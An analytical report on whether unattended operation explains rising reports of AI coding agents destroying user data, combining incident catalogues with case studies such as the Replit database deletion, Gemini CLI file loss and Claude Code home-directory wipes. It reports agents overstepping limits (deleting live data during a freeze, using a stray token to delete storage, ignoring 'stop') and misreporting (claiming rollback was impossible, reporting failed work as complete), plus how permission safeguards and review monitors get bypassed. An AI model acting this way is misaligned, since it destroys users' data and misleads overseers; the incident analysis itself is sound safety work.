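# Does unattended operation explain the rise in reported destructive AI agent incidents?

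## The reported rise and the explanations for it

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, edits files and calls outside services to complete a task that a person has described. Since mid-2025, users have reported more and more cases in which an agent destroyed something they wanted to keep, such as a company's live database or a folder of photographs. A common explanation is that people now leave agents running unattended, so nobody is there to stop them before they do damage.

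The explanation matters because it affects which remedy makes sense. If the losses happen because nobody is watching, a company could sensibly require a person to be present in each session, which should prevent many of them. If the agent would have deleted the database even with its user watching, that rule would take up many working hours and save little data. The company would then do better to work on backups or on keeping live passwords out of the agent's reach. We can't tell from incident reports alone which explanation is right, because they cover the runs that went wrong and leave out the unattended runs that ended well.

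### How an agent comes to delete things

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". The model proposes a command, the program runs it on the developer's machine and returns the output, and the model picks the next command. A run is this repeated process, from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The commands often run with the developer's own permissions, so if the tests connect to the live database, an agent that can run the tests may also be able to delete everything in it.

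A destructive incident is an event in which an agent, with no attacker involved, deletes or overwrites something its user wanted to keep. This can happen without any obvious malfunction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company's own coding agent, includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

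The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before the product runs it. Claude Code's Manual setting lets the agent read files freely but stops it before most commands that change files, run in the shell or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Gemini CLI also asks by default before it writes files or runs shell commands, according to Google's *Core concepts*. OpenAI's Codex instead works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, and asks when it needs access beyond those limits.

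In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user to ask for approval. People respond by approving the prompts (Claude Code's users accept 93% of them) or by writing standing permissions. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". That rule permits almost anything, since a Python script can, for example, delete files.

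Users may instead switch to bypass mode, in which commands run with neither permission prompts nor an automatic check. This mode is called "YOLO" in Gemini CLI, and the Claude Code flag for it is "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the user's own system. A few stops remain in bypass mode. Claude Code still halts when it recognises a command to erase the home directory, though Anthropic has since added a variable, whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY", that removes this stop too. The stop applies to the two standard Unix delete commands (Windows has a similar one), so a different command that wipes the same directory can still go through.

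An automatic check falls between these arrangements. A second model reviews commands in place of a person and can block them. In Anthropic's version, auto mode, the reviewing model originally received the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not persuade it to approve a command. When the check blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement, with one setting for when the agent asks for approval and a separate one for whether the user or a reviewer agent answers the request.

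Such a check reduces stops for human approval by a factor of roughly 200, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Anthropic tested the first version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% through. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the reviewing model has changed since. More people now rely on a check of this kind. In September 2026, auto mode was the default in Claude Code on three of Anthropic's subscription plans. By late November, it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for some organisations with special settings.

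### Presence and approval

"Unattended" can mean that no one is present or that the agent can run commands without approval. The two can occur separately, since a user can turn off every approval prompt and still read the agent's output as it works.

Some products have separate settings for the two questions. Moonshot AI's *kimi Command*, a reference page for a coding agent from a Chinese AI company, lists a "--yolo" option that approves every command but still lets the agent ask the user questions. Another option, "--afk" (away from keyboard), approves every command and also dismisses the agent's questions, for use when nobody will be at the terminal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code CLI Quick Reference* describes much the same two options, named "--yolo" and "--auto".

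Three kinds of run follow from this, which one task can illustrate. A developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete a folder the developer needs.

- In an approved run, the product asks a person to allow each consequential command. The delete command appears on the screen, and nothing happens until the developer presses a key.
- In a watched run, commands go ahead without prompts while a person follows along and can interrupt. The developer sees the agent heading for the wrong folder and stops it, if there is time. A deletion can be over in less than a second.
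- In an unattended run, no person follows the work, with or without an automatic check on commands. The developer starts the job at six, goes home, and finds the folder gone in the morning.

The fourth combination, with prompts on and nobody there to answer them, hardly works because the agent stops at its first prompt and waits. Claude Code's scripted runs have no screen to show a prompt on, so they block any command that would need approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended therefore has a practical reason to give up approval as well, which is why unattended runs so often have no approval step.

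Presence and approval still need to be separated because they point to different remedies. Comparing watched with unattended runs shows the value of having somebody there, while comparing approved with watched runs shows the value of requiring that person's approval. A company could pay an employee to watch runs and gain almost nothing if the protection comes from the approval prompt, or add prompts and gain almost nothing if it comes from the employee's presence.

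The permission mode alone doesn't show whether anyone was present, and Claude Code itself has to infer it. When an agent in auto or bypass mode in the terminal tries to erase the home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If no one answers, it refuses the command and lets the agent continue. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them. If the automatic check blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. A scripted run usually has no user to ask, so the blocked command does not run and the agent keeps working.

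Incident records have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, grades each event by how independently the system acted. It classes the best-known deletion, in which a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database in July 2025, as "semi-autonomous" because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, within a task its user had delegated. This grade covers approval, but not whether the user was watching at the time.

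### The rise in numbers

The clearest yearly count comes from ROGUE-AI, a catalogue and testing project by four researchers at Texas A&M University. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) searched the web for reports, checked them against fuller sources where they could, and found 199 eligible incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An incident qualified only if an agent chose an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and failures of research prototypes did not count.

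| Incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue | 2025 (12 months) | 2026 (first 10 months) | Per month, 2025 | Per month, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | 50 | 59 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 1.4 times |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 times |
| All | 63 | 136 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 2.6 times |

Almost all of the growth comes from incidents without an attacker, the category that includes destructive incidents. Their monthly number rose about sevenfold, but that figure is based on a starting count of only 13. Even if the incidents were independent, chance alone means the true growth could be anywhere from about fourfold to about thirteenfold. Some incidents may also be mislabelled as having or not having an attacker. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild, it agreed with the original attacker label in 66 of them. Errors on that scale could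 shift the sevenfold figure noticeably but would not eliminate the rise.

A bigger difficulty is that the count covers much more than deletions. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents; the rest involve browser agents, office assistants, payment bots and so on. By type of evidence, 72 incidents caused harm in the wild, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a commercial product, 10 come from reports on attack campaigns, and 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations of their models. That last group has little to do with developers leaving agents unattended. The catalogue also includes an episode from July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test contacted each other through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The episode belongs on the "no attacker" side because no attacker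 directed the agents, but no user lost a file to a careless delete command.

Wang and colleagues don't break the evaluations down by year, but their totals limit how much evaluations could inflate the rise. Over both years the catalogue holds 90 incidents without an attacker. Of these, 62 did harm in the wild and one was a researcher's demonstration. Nearly all of the other 27 must be company evaluations, because the only other group is attack campaigns. Even in the worst case for the trend, where all 28 incidents outside the wild fell in 2026, incidents that did real harm without an attacker would have gone from 13 in 2025 to 49 in the first ten months of 2026, about four and a half times as many per month.

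The catalogue gives much weaker support for a rise in deletions specifically. Data loss is the most common harm in the wild, with 32 of the 72 incidents, ahead of leaked data and agents that broke out of their confines, with 10 each. Wang and colleagues don't split the 32 by year. Since 10 of the 72 incidents had an attacker, between 22 and 32 of the data losses had none. The catalogue has only 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025, so at most 13 of these data losses date from that year and at least 9 from 2026. The published totals could therefore fit no increase in deletions. This is unlikely, since it requires nearly every accident in 2025 to have been a deletion and most of those in 2026 to have been something else. Still, the sevenfold figure measures agent accidents in general, so it is only a proxy for the change in deletions.

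Kumar and colleagues go further and refuse to infer any trend in risk from counts like these. Their registry also contains many accidents (92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which harmed a real party). They point out that the number of entries depends on who publishes and that nobody knows how many runs took place, so a count of reports can't give a failure rate. They are right about the failure rate, but the rise in reports still needs an explanation, which may have little to do with how dangerous a single run is.

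### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that there are more runs. If people use agents seven times as much and nothing else changes, they should expect seven times as many accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the number of incidents will probably grow as agents become more widely deployed. If this explanation is right, the quality of supervision may not have changed since early 2025.

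Another explanation is that the loss rate, the share of runs that end in a destructive incident, is higher when nobody watches. People tend to forget that this can explain the rise only if the share of unattended runs has also grown. If half of all runs were unattended in 2025 and half are unattended now, unattended operation may explain why losses happen, but it can't explain why reports of them have risen.

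Most people who lose a folder to an agent presumably restore a backup and tell no one outside the office. But the publicity rate, the share of destructive incidents that end up in a public report, may have risen as journalists took an interest and victims learned that such stories find readers. In the catalogue, the monthly number of incidents with an attacker, found through the same searches, rose only by a factor of 1.4. A general increase in attention to agents, or in the ease of finding reports about them, therefore probably doesn't explain the sevenfold rise by itself. This is a weak check because most incidents with an attacker are demonstrations that security researchers publish as part of their job, so public interest in accidents could have risen sharply without affecting them.

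The remaining explanation is wider access. An agent working on a copy of a project can ruin only the copy, but one that holds the passwords to a company's cloud account can take down the company's website. This happened to the online course provider DataTalks.Club when Claude Code ran a command that removed its live systems. With access like that, a mistake can do serious damage whether or not anyone is watching. Among the 72 incidents in the wild, the most common cause in Wang and colleagues' labelling is a wrong target (23 incidents), such as a live database mistaken for a test one. The second most common is what they call unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a high-impact step "without the confirmation, limit or scoping a human process would require". This label combines two of the explanations, since a missing confirmation is a failure of supervision and a missing limit is a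 matter of access.

The pieces fit together in one line, which is true by definition as long as each incident counts as one report:

reports = runs × loss rate × publicity rate

Access and supervision both affect the loss rate. If a company gives its agents passwords to live systems in the same month that it stops watching them, its loss rate will rise, and it won't know which change caused the rise. The loss rate also depends on the models, and better ones could lower it while the other factors raise it.

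Unattended operation can also increase reported incidents by increasing the number of runs. Trębacz and colleagues note that frequent prompts often make long background sessions impossible, and a person who has to answer them can look after only so many agents. Without the prompts, the same person can start ten at once. Reports would then rise even if unattended runs were no more dangerous than watched ones. In that case, a rule requiring people to attend sessions again would reduce reports mainly by reducing the amount of work agents do.

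## Who was watching during the best-known deletions

Of eleven well-known deletions between July 2025 and September 2026, none was clearly unattended. In three, a person was in the session when the data disappeared. The other eight can't be classified, often because the victim wrote about the lost files but said little about what they were doing at the time.

To classify a case, we need to know whether anyone was in the session and whether anyone approved the destructive command. To explain the loss, it also helps to know what the user had told the agent, what went wrong technically, and whether the data was recovered. The victim's posts are usually the best evidence. The agent's explanations are much weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain its mistake will produce a plausible answer whether or not it has any record of the cause.

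### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with Replit's agent. He described what he wanted in plain language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent deleted all of these records during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

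The freeze was an instruction that nothing in the product enforced. The project's file of standing instructions contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account connects those warnings to the freeze, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) places the remark straight after a different complaint, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. It therefore isn't certain that all eleven warnings were about leaving the code and data alone.

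Lemkin's posts give conflicting evidence about whether he was there. In one of the first, he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now", which suggests he had come back and found it empty. Fast Company's article, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, likewise says that Lemkin declared the freeze and later returned to the project to find the records gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* also describes him discovering the loss, on the ninth day.

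A thread he started on 18 July leaves more room for doubt. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces its opening, in which Lemkin describes the previous day. He and the agent had rewritten the app's main pages by the end of the day, he wrote, "And then — it deleted our production database." 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent said that Lemkin had immediately written "No" and "Stop", but too late. Both passages could describe a deletion in the middle of a working session.

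Both versions could be true if there were two separate events. In the messages that 80 Level quotes, the agent first reported that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that the database now appeared empty. It then admitted that it had run the command "npm run db:push" because it had "panicked" when it saw the empty database. This kind of command changes a database's structure to match the one in the project's code, and it can delete tables. But if the agent had the order right, the data was already gone when the command ran. Lemkin could therefore have been away when the data was lost but present when the agent ran the command he tried to stop.

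The agent's account is too inconsistent to establish whether Lemkin was present during the deletion. According to the same messages, the database tool had detected no changes to make, in which case the command should have left the data alone. Yet the agent also said it had destroyed everything. Lemkin's full record of the session might resolve this, but The Stack noted that he had not posted his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and NDTV reported that he promised a postmortem to find out "exactly what happened". His confirmation doesn't establish when the deletion took place, so Lemkin's presence has to count as unknown.

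It is unclear whether anyone was watching this run, but the deletion was definitely not approved. Lemkin complained that the agent had acted without permission, the agent agreed in its messages, and Masad called the deletion unacceptable.

There is some evidence that watching would not have been enough. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze and, by his account, the agent broke it within seconds while he was there, in their first exchange of the day. He reported no lost data that time.

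The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database both for testing an app and for running it. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Within days Replit began separating test and live databases, and SaaStr judged that this would have prevented the deletion entirely. If so, it would have protected the data whether or not Lemkin was watching the agent.

Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback, which the agent had told him was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack found the rollback feature described in Replit's quick-start documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known how often AI systems make false statements, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the database was gone.

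### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was watching when Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, lost his files. He was trying it out on files left over from his experiments with Claude, and he announced the loss on the forum Hacker News as "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and links to what Gupta presented as the full record of the conversation.

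Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder, according to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). Gemini replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and suggested creating the new folder first and then moving the files. This was a reasonable plan, but the command to create the folder failed, and Gemini carried on as if it had worked.

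According to Gupta, if a Windows command tries to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist, it renames the file instead. Suppose the old folder holds notes.txt, app.py and data.csv, and the new folder is supposed to be called "anuraag_xyz project".

1. The first move turns notes.txt into a file called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The second move gives app.py the same name, which overwrites the notes.
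3. The third does the same with data.csv, which overwrites app.py.

One file is left, with the contents of whichever file Gemini moved last. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had worked out this explanation with the help of AI. A commenter quotes that caveat in the Hacker News thread, which the site frontpage copies. We can be more confident about the order of events than about exactly how Windows handled each move.

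In *Remediation*, Vanlightly uses the transcript to describe what came next. Gemini listed the old folder, found no files there and reported that this stage of the work was complete. Gupta saw that everything was gone and asked it to undo the operation. He had also looked for the new folder on his desktop without finding it, according to a Mashable report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Gemini searched several times and then gave up. One obstacle was a security restriction that kept it from looking outside the project folder, which by then was empty. Gupta's attempt to recover the files failed.

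WinBuzzer, Vanlightly and Mashable don't report whether Gupta approved the moves. If Gemini CLI's permission prompts were already on by default in July 2025, he either allowed the moves, one at a time or with a standing permission, or had turned the prompts off. Whether he saw prompts may have made little difference in this case. The move commands matched what he had asked for, and they did damage only because an earlier command had failed and Gemini did not detect the failure. To catch the mistake at the prompt, Gupta would have had to check for himself that the new folder existed.

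### Claude Code home directories, October to December 2025

In the last three months of 2025, three users of Claude Code reported that it had deleted their home directories, the folders that hold almost all of a user's files, from documents to saved passwords. One of the three said that bypass mode was off, and there is no good evidence that it was on for either of the others. The blog post *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* nevertheless treats one of these losses as the most public disaster of bypass mode.

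**Wolak, October.** Mike Wolak filed a bug report on 21 October. He had been working on a firmware project in Ubuntu Linux, on a Windows machine, when Claude Code ran the Unix delete command "rm -rf" from the top of the file system. His logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as /bin and /etc, which the agent had no right to delete. It did have the right to delete Wolak's own files, and it deleted all of them, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. (Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in stories like this one.)

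Wolak reported that he was not running in bypass mode. His case therefore matters to anyone who blames switched-off prompts, but it doesn't show that he approved the command. Docker writes that the permission system failed to spot the danger "before the user approved it", which implies that he did. Yurukusa, in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, describes what is probably the same deletion and says that no confirmation dialog appeared. Docker and Yurukusa both promote safety tools, so neither source is neutral. The command itself might have settled the question, but according to *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, Claude Code's conversation log kept only the command's output.

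With prompts on, the command could still have got through. Wolak might have approved something that looked harmless. For example, an agent could propose "rm -rf $BUILD/*", where $BUILD holds the name of a temporary folder. If $BUILD has no value, the shell replaces it with nothing and the command becomes "rm -rf /*", which deletes everything it can from the top of the disk down. The prompt would show only the first version. Or a standing permission from earlier in the project might have covered the command.

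The third possibility is that the prompt never appeared. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on frontpage reported that Claude had deleted a whole database while helping to change its structure, and that it "didn't prompt me first like it had been doing", although auto-accept was off. This is an anonymous anecdote, but it's a reason not to assume that a run was approved because prompts were switched on.

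Wolak was present if he approved the command, but he may have been away if a standing permission let it through or the prompt failed. The permission setting in this case is therefore known, but the level of supervision is not.

The developer Jeffrey Urban reported the second loss in issue 12637 at the end of November. In an earlier session, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named "~", which Unix shells also use as shorthand for the user's home directory. When the agent later tried to remove the folder, it deleted the home directory instead.

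The two accounts differ on the command. According to Docker, the agent ran "rm -rf ~" without quotation marks around the tilde, so the shell read it as the home directory. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* says the command was "rm -rf *", and that the shell expanded the asterisk into a list that included the tilde, then expanded the tilde into the home directory. Docker's version is more believable, because standard shells expand a tilde before an asterisk and don't go back over the results. The second command would have deleted the stray folder and everything else visible beside it, but the shell would not have expanded the tilde into the home directory.

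Neither account covers Urban's permission setting or whether he was following the session. He wrote that the loss was still "super frustrating to recover from", which suggests he recovered at most some of his data.

A Reddit user reported the most famous of the three deletions in a short post in early December. They had asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old project, and wrote that it "nuked my whole Mac". In the post, which survives in a copy titled *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user asked whether this had happened to anyone else and whether the damage was reversible. They didn't say where they were at the time or how they had set permissions.

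The post also includes a diagnosis by Claude, which had read the user's log. It picked out this command:

rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/

The first three items are project folders, and the last is the home directory. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted the diagnosis the next day, and the story spread widely from there.

Readers quickly asked about bypass mode, which the user had not mentioned. When tamnd shared the post on Hacker News as *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter thought there was little evidence that the deletion had happened. Another complained that the user had replied to questions without addressing bypass mode. Docker later followed its account of the case with the dangers of running in that mode, and *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* puts the case under the same heading, but neither gives any evidence that the user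 had switched it on.

Whether permission prompts were on matters more here than it did for Gupta, because the mistake was visible in the command. A prompt would have shown the "~/" at the end of a short line. If prompts were on, the user probably failed to read the command, but if they were off, a prompt might well have saved the files. It is also unclear whether any files were recovered. Docker says none were, because modern Macs wipe deleted data from the disk almost immediately, but the original poster only asked whether recovery was possible.

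### Later cases

Two deletions from early 2026 involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The investor Nick Davidov used it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, according to Docker. The commands bypassed the Mac's Trash, and Davidov recovered the photos only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. He must have been present to give permission, but it's unclear whether he was still watching when Cowork deleted the photos.

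The developer James McAulay was present when Cowork deleted about 11 gigabytes with "rm -rf". He was filming a test of how well it could organise folders, and he had told it to keep user data. Cowork ticked off "Delete user data folder" on its own task list. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* describes the deletion as happening live on camera.

A person was also in the session when DataTalks.Club lost its live systems in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it has built. That record was on his old computer, so Terraform started to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed and asked the agent to clean them up. He then supplied the old record, which also covered the live course platform. The agent proposed "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the record. Grigorev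 says the reasoning seemed logical to him, so he didn't stop it. Amazon's support staff restored the database about a day later.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026 to an agent running in the code editor Cursor. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test system when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data. It's unclear whether anyone was watching the session, but nine seconds is little time to notice such a request and work out what it will do.

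The remaining two cases are a database loss with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and the deletion of 48,000 files that September. Without a first-hand account of either, it is unclear who was watching. The CyberSec Guru describes a Claude Code loss that may be the July one. The command "rm -rf /*" ran inside Linux on a Windows machine and destroyed live databases and web services, then continued into the folder that gives Linux access to the Windows drives. This account explains how the damage spread, but it doesn't help establish whether anyone was watching in the July case.

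### The cases side by side

| Case | Person in session | Fatal command approved | What the user had told the agent | Technical error | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person clearly present** | | | | | |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Move files to a new folder | Folder creation failed, so moves overwrote files | No |
| Claude Cowork (McAulay), January 2026 | Yes, filming | Unknown | Organise folders, keep user data | Deleted the user data folder | Unknown |
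| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Yes | User let it proceed | Remove duplicate systems | Terraform record included the live platform | Yes |
| **Cannot be classified** | | | | | |
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown, accounts conflict | No | Change nothing | Shared test and live database; exact cause unclear | Yes |
| Claude Code (Wolak), October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, accounts conflict | Work on a firmware project | Deletion started at the top of the file system | Unknown |
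| Claude Code (Urban), November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shell read "~" as the home directory | Unclear, partial at most |
| Claude Code (Reddit), December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Clean up packages in an old project | Home directory included in the delete command | No, according to Docker |
| Claude Cowork (Davidov), early 2026 | Unknown at the moment of loss | Only for temporary files | Organise a desktop | Deleted the wrong folder | Yes |
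| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Routine work on a test system | Used a stray token to delete live storage | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 database loss, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Clearly unattended** | | | | | |
| None | | | | | |

Gupta, McAulay and Grigorev were all present in the three cases at the top, and Grigorev even knew which command was coming. These cases are enough to reject the strongest version of the unattended explanation, that such losses happen only because nobody is there.

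We can conclude much less from the empty group at the bottom, because it is easier to establish that someone was present than that no one was. A person who was in the session can describe what they saw, and their replies to the agent may survive in a screenshot. But if they were asleep or in a meeting, they have to volunteer that fact, which may be embarrassing. So we should expect unattended losses to go unclassified more often than watched ones. Three cases is also a very small sample. If half of all destructive incidents were unattended, three chosen at random would all have a person present one time in eight.

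The bigger problem is that the table contains only failures. To get the relative risk (the loss rate of unattended runs divided by the loss rate of runs with a person present), we'd have to know how many runs of each kind took place:

relative risk = (unattended losses ÷ losses with a person present) × (runs with a person present ÷ unattended runs)

The eleven cases are consistent with unattended runs being either much riskier or safer than attended ones, because eight of the cases are unclassified and we don't know what share of runs people attend. If all eight were unattended, the ratio of unattended to attended cases is 8 to 3. Unattended runs would then be about 2.7 times as risky as attended ones if people attend half of all runs, 24 times as risky if they attend nine in ten, and 0.3 times as risky if they attend one in ten. If a person was present in all eight, the relative risk of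 unattended runs is zero, however many there were.

Full information about all eleven cases would narrow the range, but it still wouldn't give a reliable rate. These are the cases that became famous, and a deletion can become famous for reasons unrelated to how common deletions are. Lemkin already had an audience following his experiment day by day, and Gemini's confession of "gross incompetence" made a good headline.

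## How often a person was present in larger collections of incidents

Eleven cases are too few to show how often a person was present when an agent destroyed something. Two studies from 2026 cover hundreds of failures each, but neither recorded whether anyone was watching. Without further assumptions, the published data are consistent with a person being present in anywhere from 2% to 99% of incidents. Two doubtful assumptions narrow that range to between about half and nearly all.

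The evidence on approval is somewhat better. In one of the studies, automatic approval contributed to the incident in 28% of reports. This figure is not the share of runs that were unattended.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which an agent misused its access to files. Most of them (205) are GitHub issues, the public bug reports attached to a software project. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws.

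The reports cover 13 products. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and GitHub's Copilot for 28. The other eight products, which include Cline and Google's Antigravity, account for the remaining 35. The researchers excluded cases where the user had asked for the destructive action and repeat reports of the same event.

The collection still seems to contain a few duplicates. Two entries, one from a user's post and the other from a security analysis, describe Antigravity wiping a D: drive with the same Windows command. A handful of duplicates would barely change the percentages. The collection also includes all three Claude Code home directory losses from late 2025, so it isn't entirely independent of the well-known cases.

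Zhong and colleagues sorted the reports into three groups:

- 158 incidents, with confirmed harm. In one, Claude Cowork copied empty iCloud placeholders instead of the real files and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.
- 49 exploits, where someone demonstrated a working attack.
- 83 weaknesses, where a report describes a flaw but no demonstrated harm.

On the project's website, Zhong and colleagues call all 290 "real incidents", but by their own count 132 involve no confirmed harm. Some of the other 158 also fall outside the definition of a destructive incident, because leaking a secret leaves the files intact. Across the incidents and exploits together, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets.

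The researchers first read 100 reports by hand and defined categories of causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest of its labels manually and refined the definitions as they went. Their description of the method gives no agreement rate, so it is hard to know how many labels another team would assign differently. Some labels changed between versions of the study. An earlier summary, *Study breakdown*, is on the website of YoloFS, the file system the researchers built in response. It attributes 226 reports partly to the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, while the published paper attributes 218.

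| Contributing cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness (weak filters, unsuitable permissions, sandbox problems) | 218 | 75% |
| Model (wrong action, ignored instruction, injected instruction) | 168 | 58% |
| User review, either kind | 105 | 36% |
| User review: automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| User review: uninformative approval prompt | 31 | 11% |

The last two rows add up to 111, so six reports must carry both labels. A prompt is uninformative if the user can't judge from it what a command will do. For example, one Codex user reported that the prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands, so anyone who approved it also approved the hidden ones.

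### What the 28% covers

The 80 reports with automatic approval cannot all be counted as unattended runs. YoloFS describes the category as including both bypass mode and users who choose "allow always". One Gemini CLI user clicked that option while installing a software package, and the agent then deleted the documents, downloads and desktop folders in their home directory. The user was present to click the option and may still have been there when the agent deleted the folders.

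Automatic approval also wasn't the only cause in these reports. The three main roles in the table account for 491 labels across 290 reports, or about 1.7 per report. One person ran Codex in "full-auto" mode, and over two days it deleted personal photos from another drive, even though the project's instruction file restricted deletion to the project folder. An approval prompt might have saved the photos, as might a model that followed the instructions or a sandbox that blocked access to that drive.

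The other 72% can't be assumed to be supervised runs either. Many reports don't mention the permission setting, and a report of a flaw may not describe any particular run. Some products also let an agent do damage without asking for permission, even when no special mode is on. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let an agent write anywhere in the project by default. Someone could leave one of these running overnight, lose a day's work, and file a report that gives no reason to label it as automatic approval.

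Nor is 28% enough to show that automatic approval is dangerous, since the relative risk also depends on how many ordinary runs used it.

The 158 confirmed incidents matter more than the full 290 reports for knowing who was present during real losses. Zhong and colleagues don't publish the causes for the incidents alone, but their totals set limits. The share of incidents with automatic approval could be anywhere from zero, if all 80 reports with automatic approval are among the 132 exploits and weaknesses, to 51%, if all 80 are incidents.

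According to the study's one-line descriptions, at least six reports involve real damage under some form of automatic approval. They include the photo deletion, the "allow always" case and one in which a Cursor agent in YOLO mode deleted everything on the user's computer. Six is about 4% of the 158 confirmed incidents, so the share with automatic approval is between 4% and 51%.

The label would apply to about 44 incidents if it were equally common in all three groups, but there's no strong reason to expect that it is. The weaknesses appear to include many complaints about excessive prompts, which would make automatic approval rarer among them than among the incidents. But they also include complaints about settings that approve too much, and those could carry the label even though nobody lost a file.

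### Clues about presence

Zhong and colleagues recorded when users noticed the harm. Among the incidents and exploits where the researchers could determine this, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Those who never noticed appear in security researchers' reports, mostly about silent theft of passwords and keys. The share of users who were present may differ from the 83% who noticed immediately.

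However, the researchers were asking how visible the damage was. Their example of late discovery is deleted code that goes unnoticed because the error messages disappear along with it, which can happen even to someone who watched the entire session. Someone who returns from lunch to an empty drive will notice at once, and could be counted in the 83% depending on how the labeller read "immediately".

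The one-line descriptions occasionally settle the matter. In at least three cases, a person was clearly there:

- A Claude Code user was debugging when the agent repeatedly deleted the code for a fire effect. They told it not to, and it immediately tried the same deletion again.
- A Gemini CLI user told the agent to stop deleting a settings file, but it was stuck in a loop and kept going.
- Another Claude Code user approved one delete command after another without reading the prompts, and lost configuration files.

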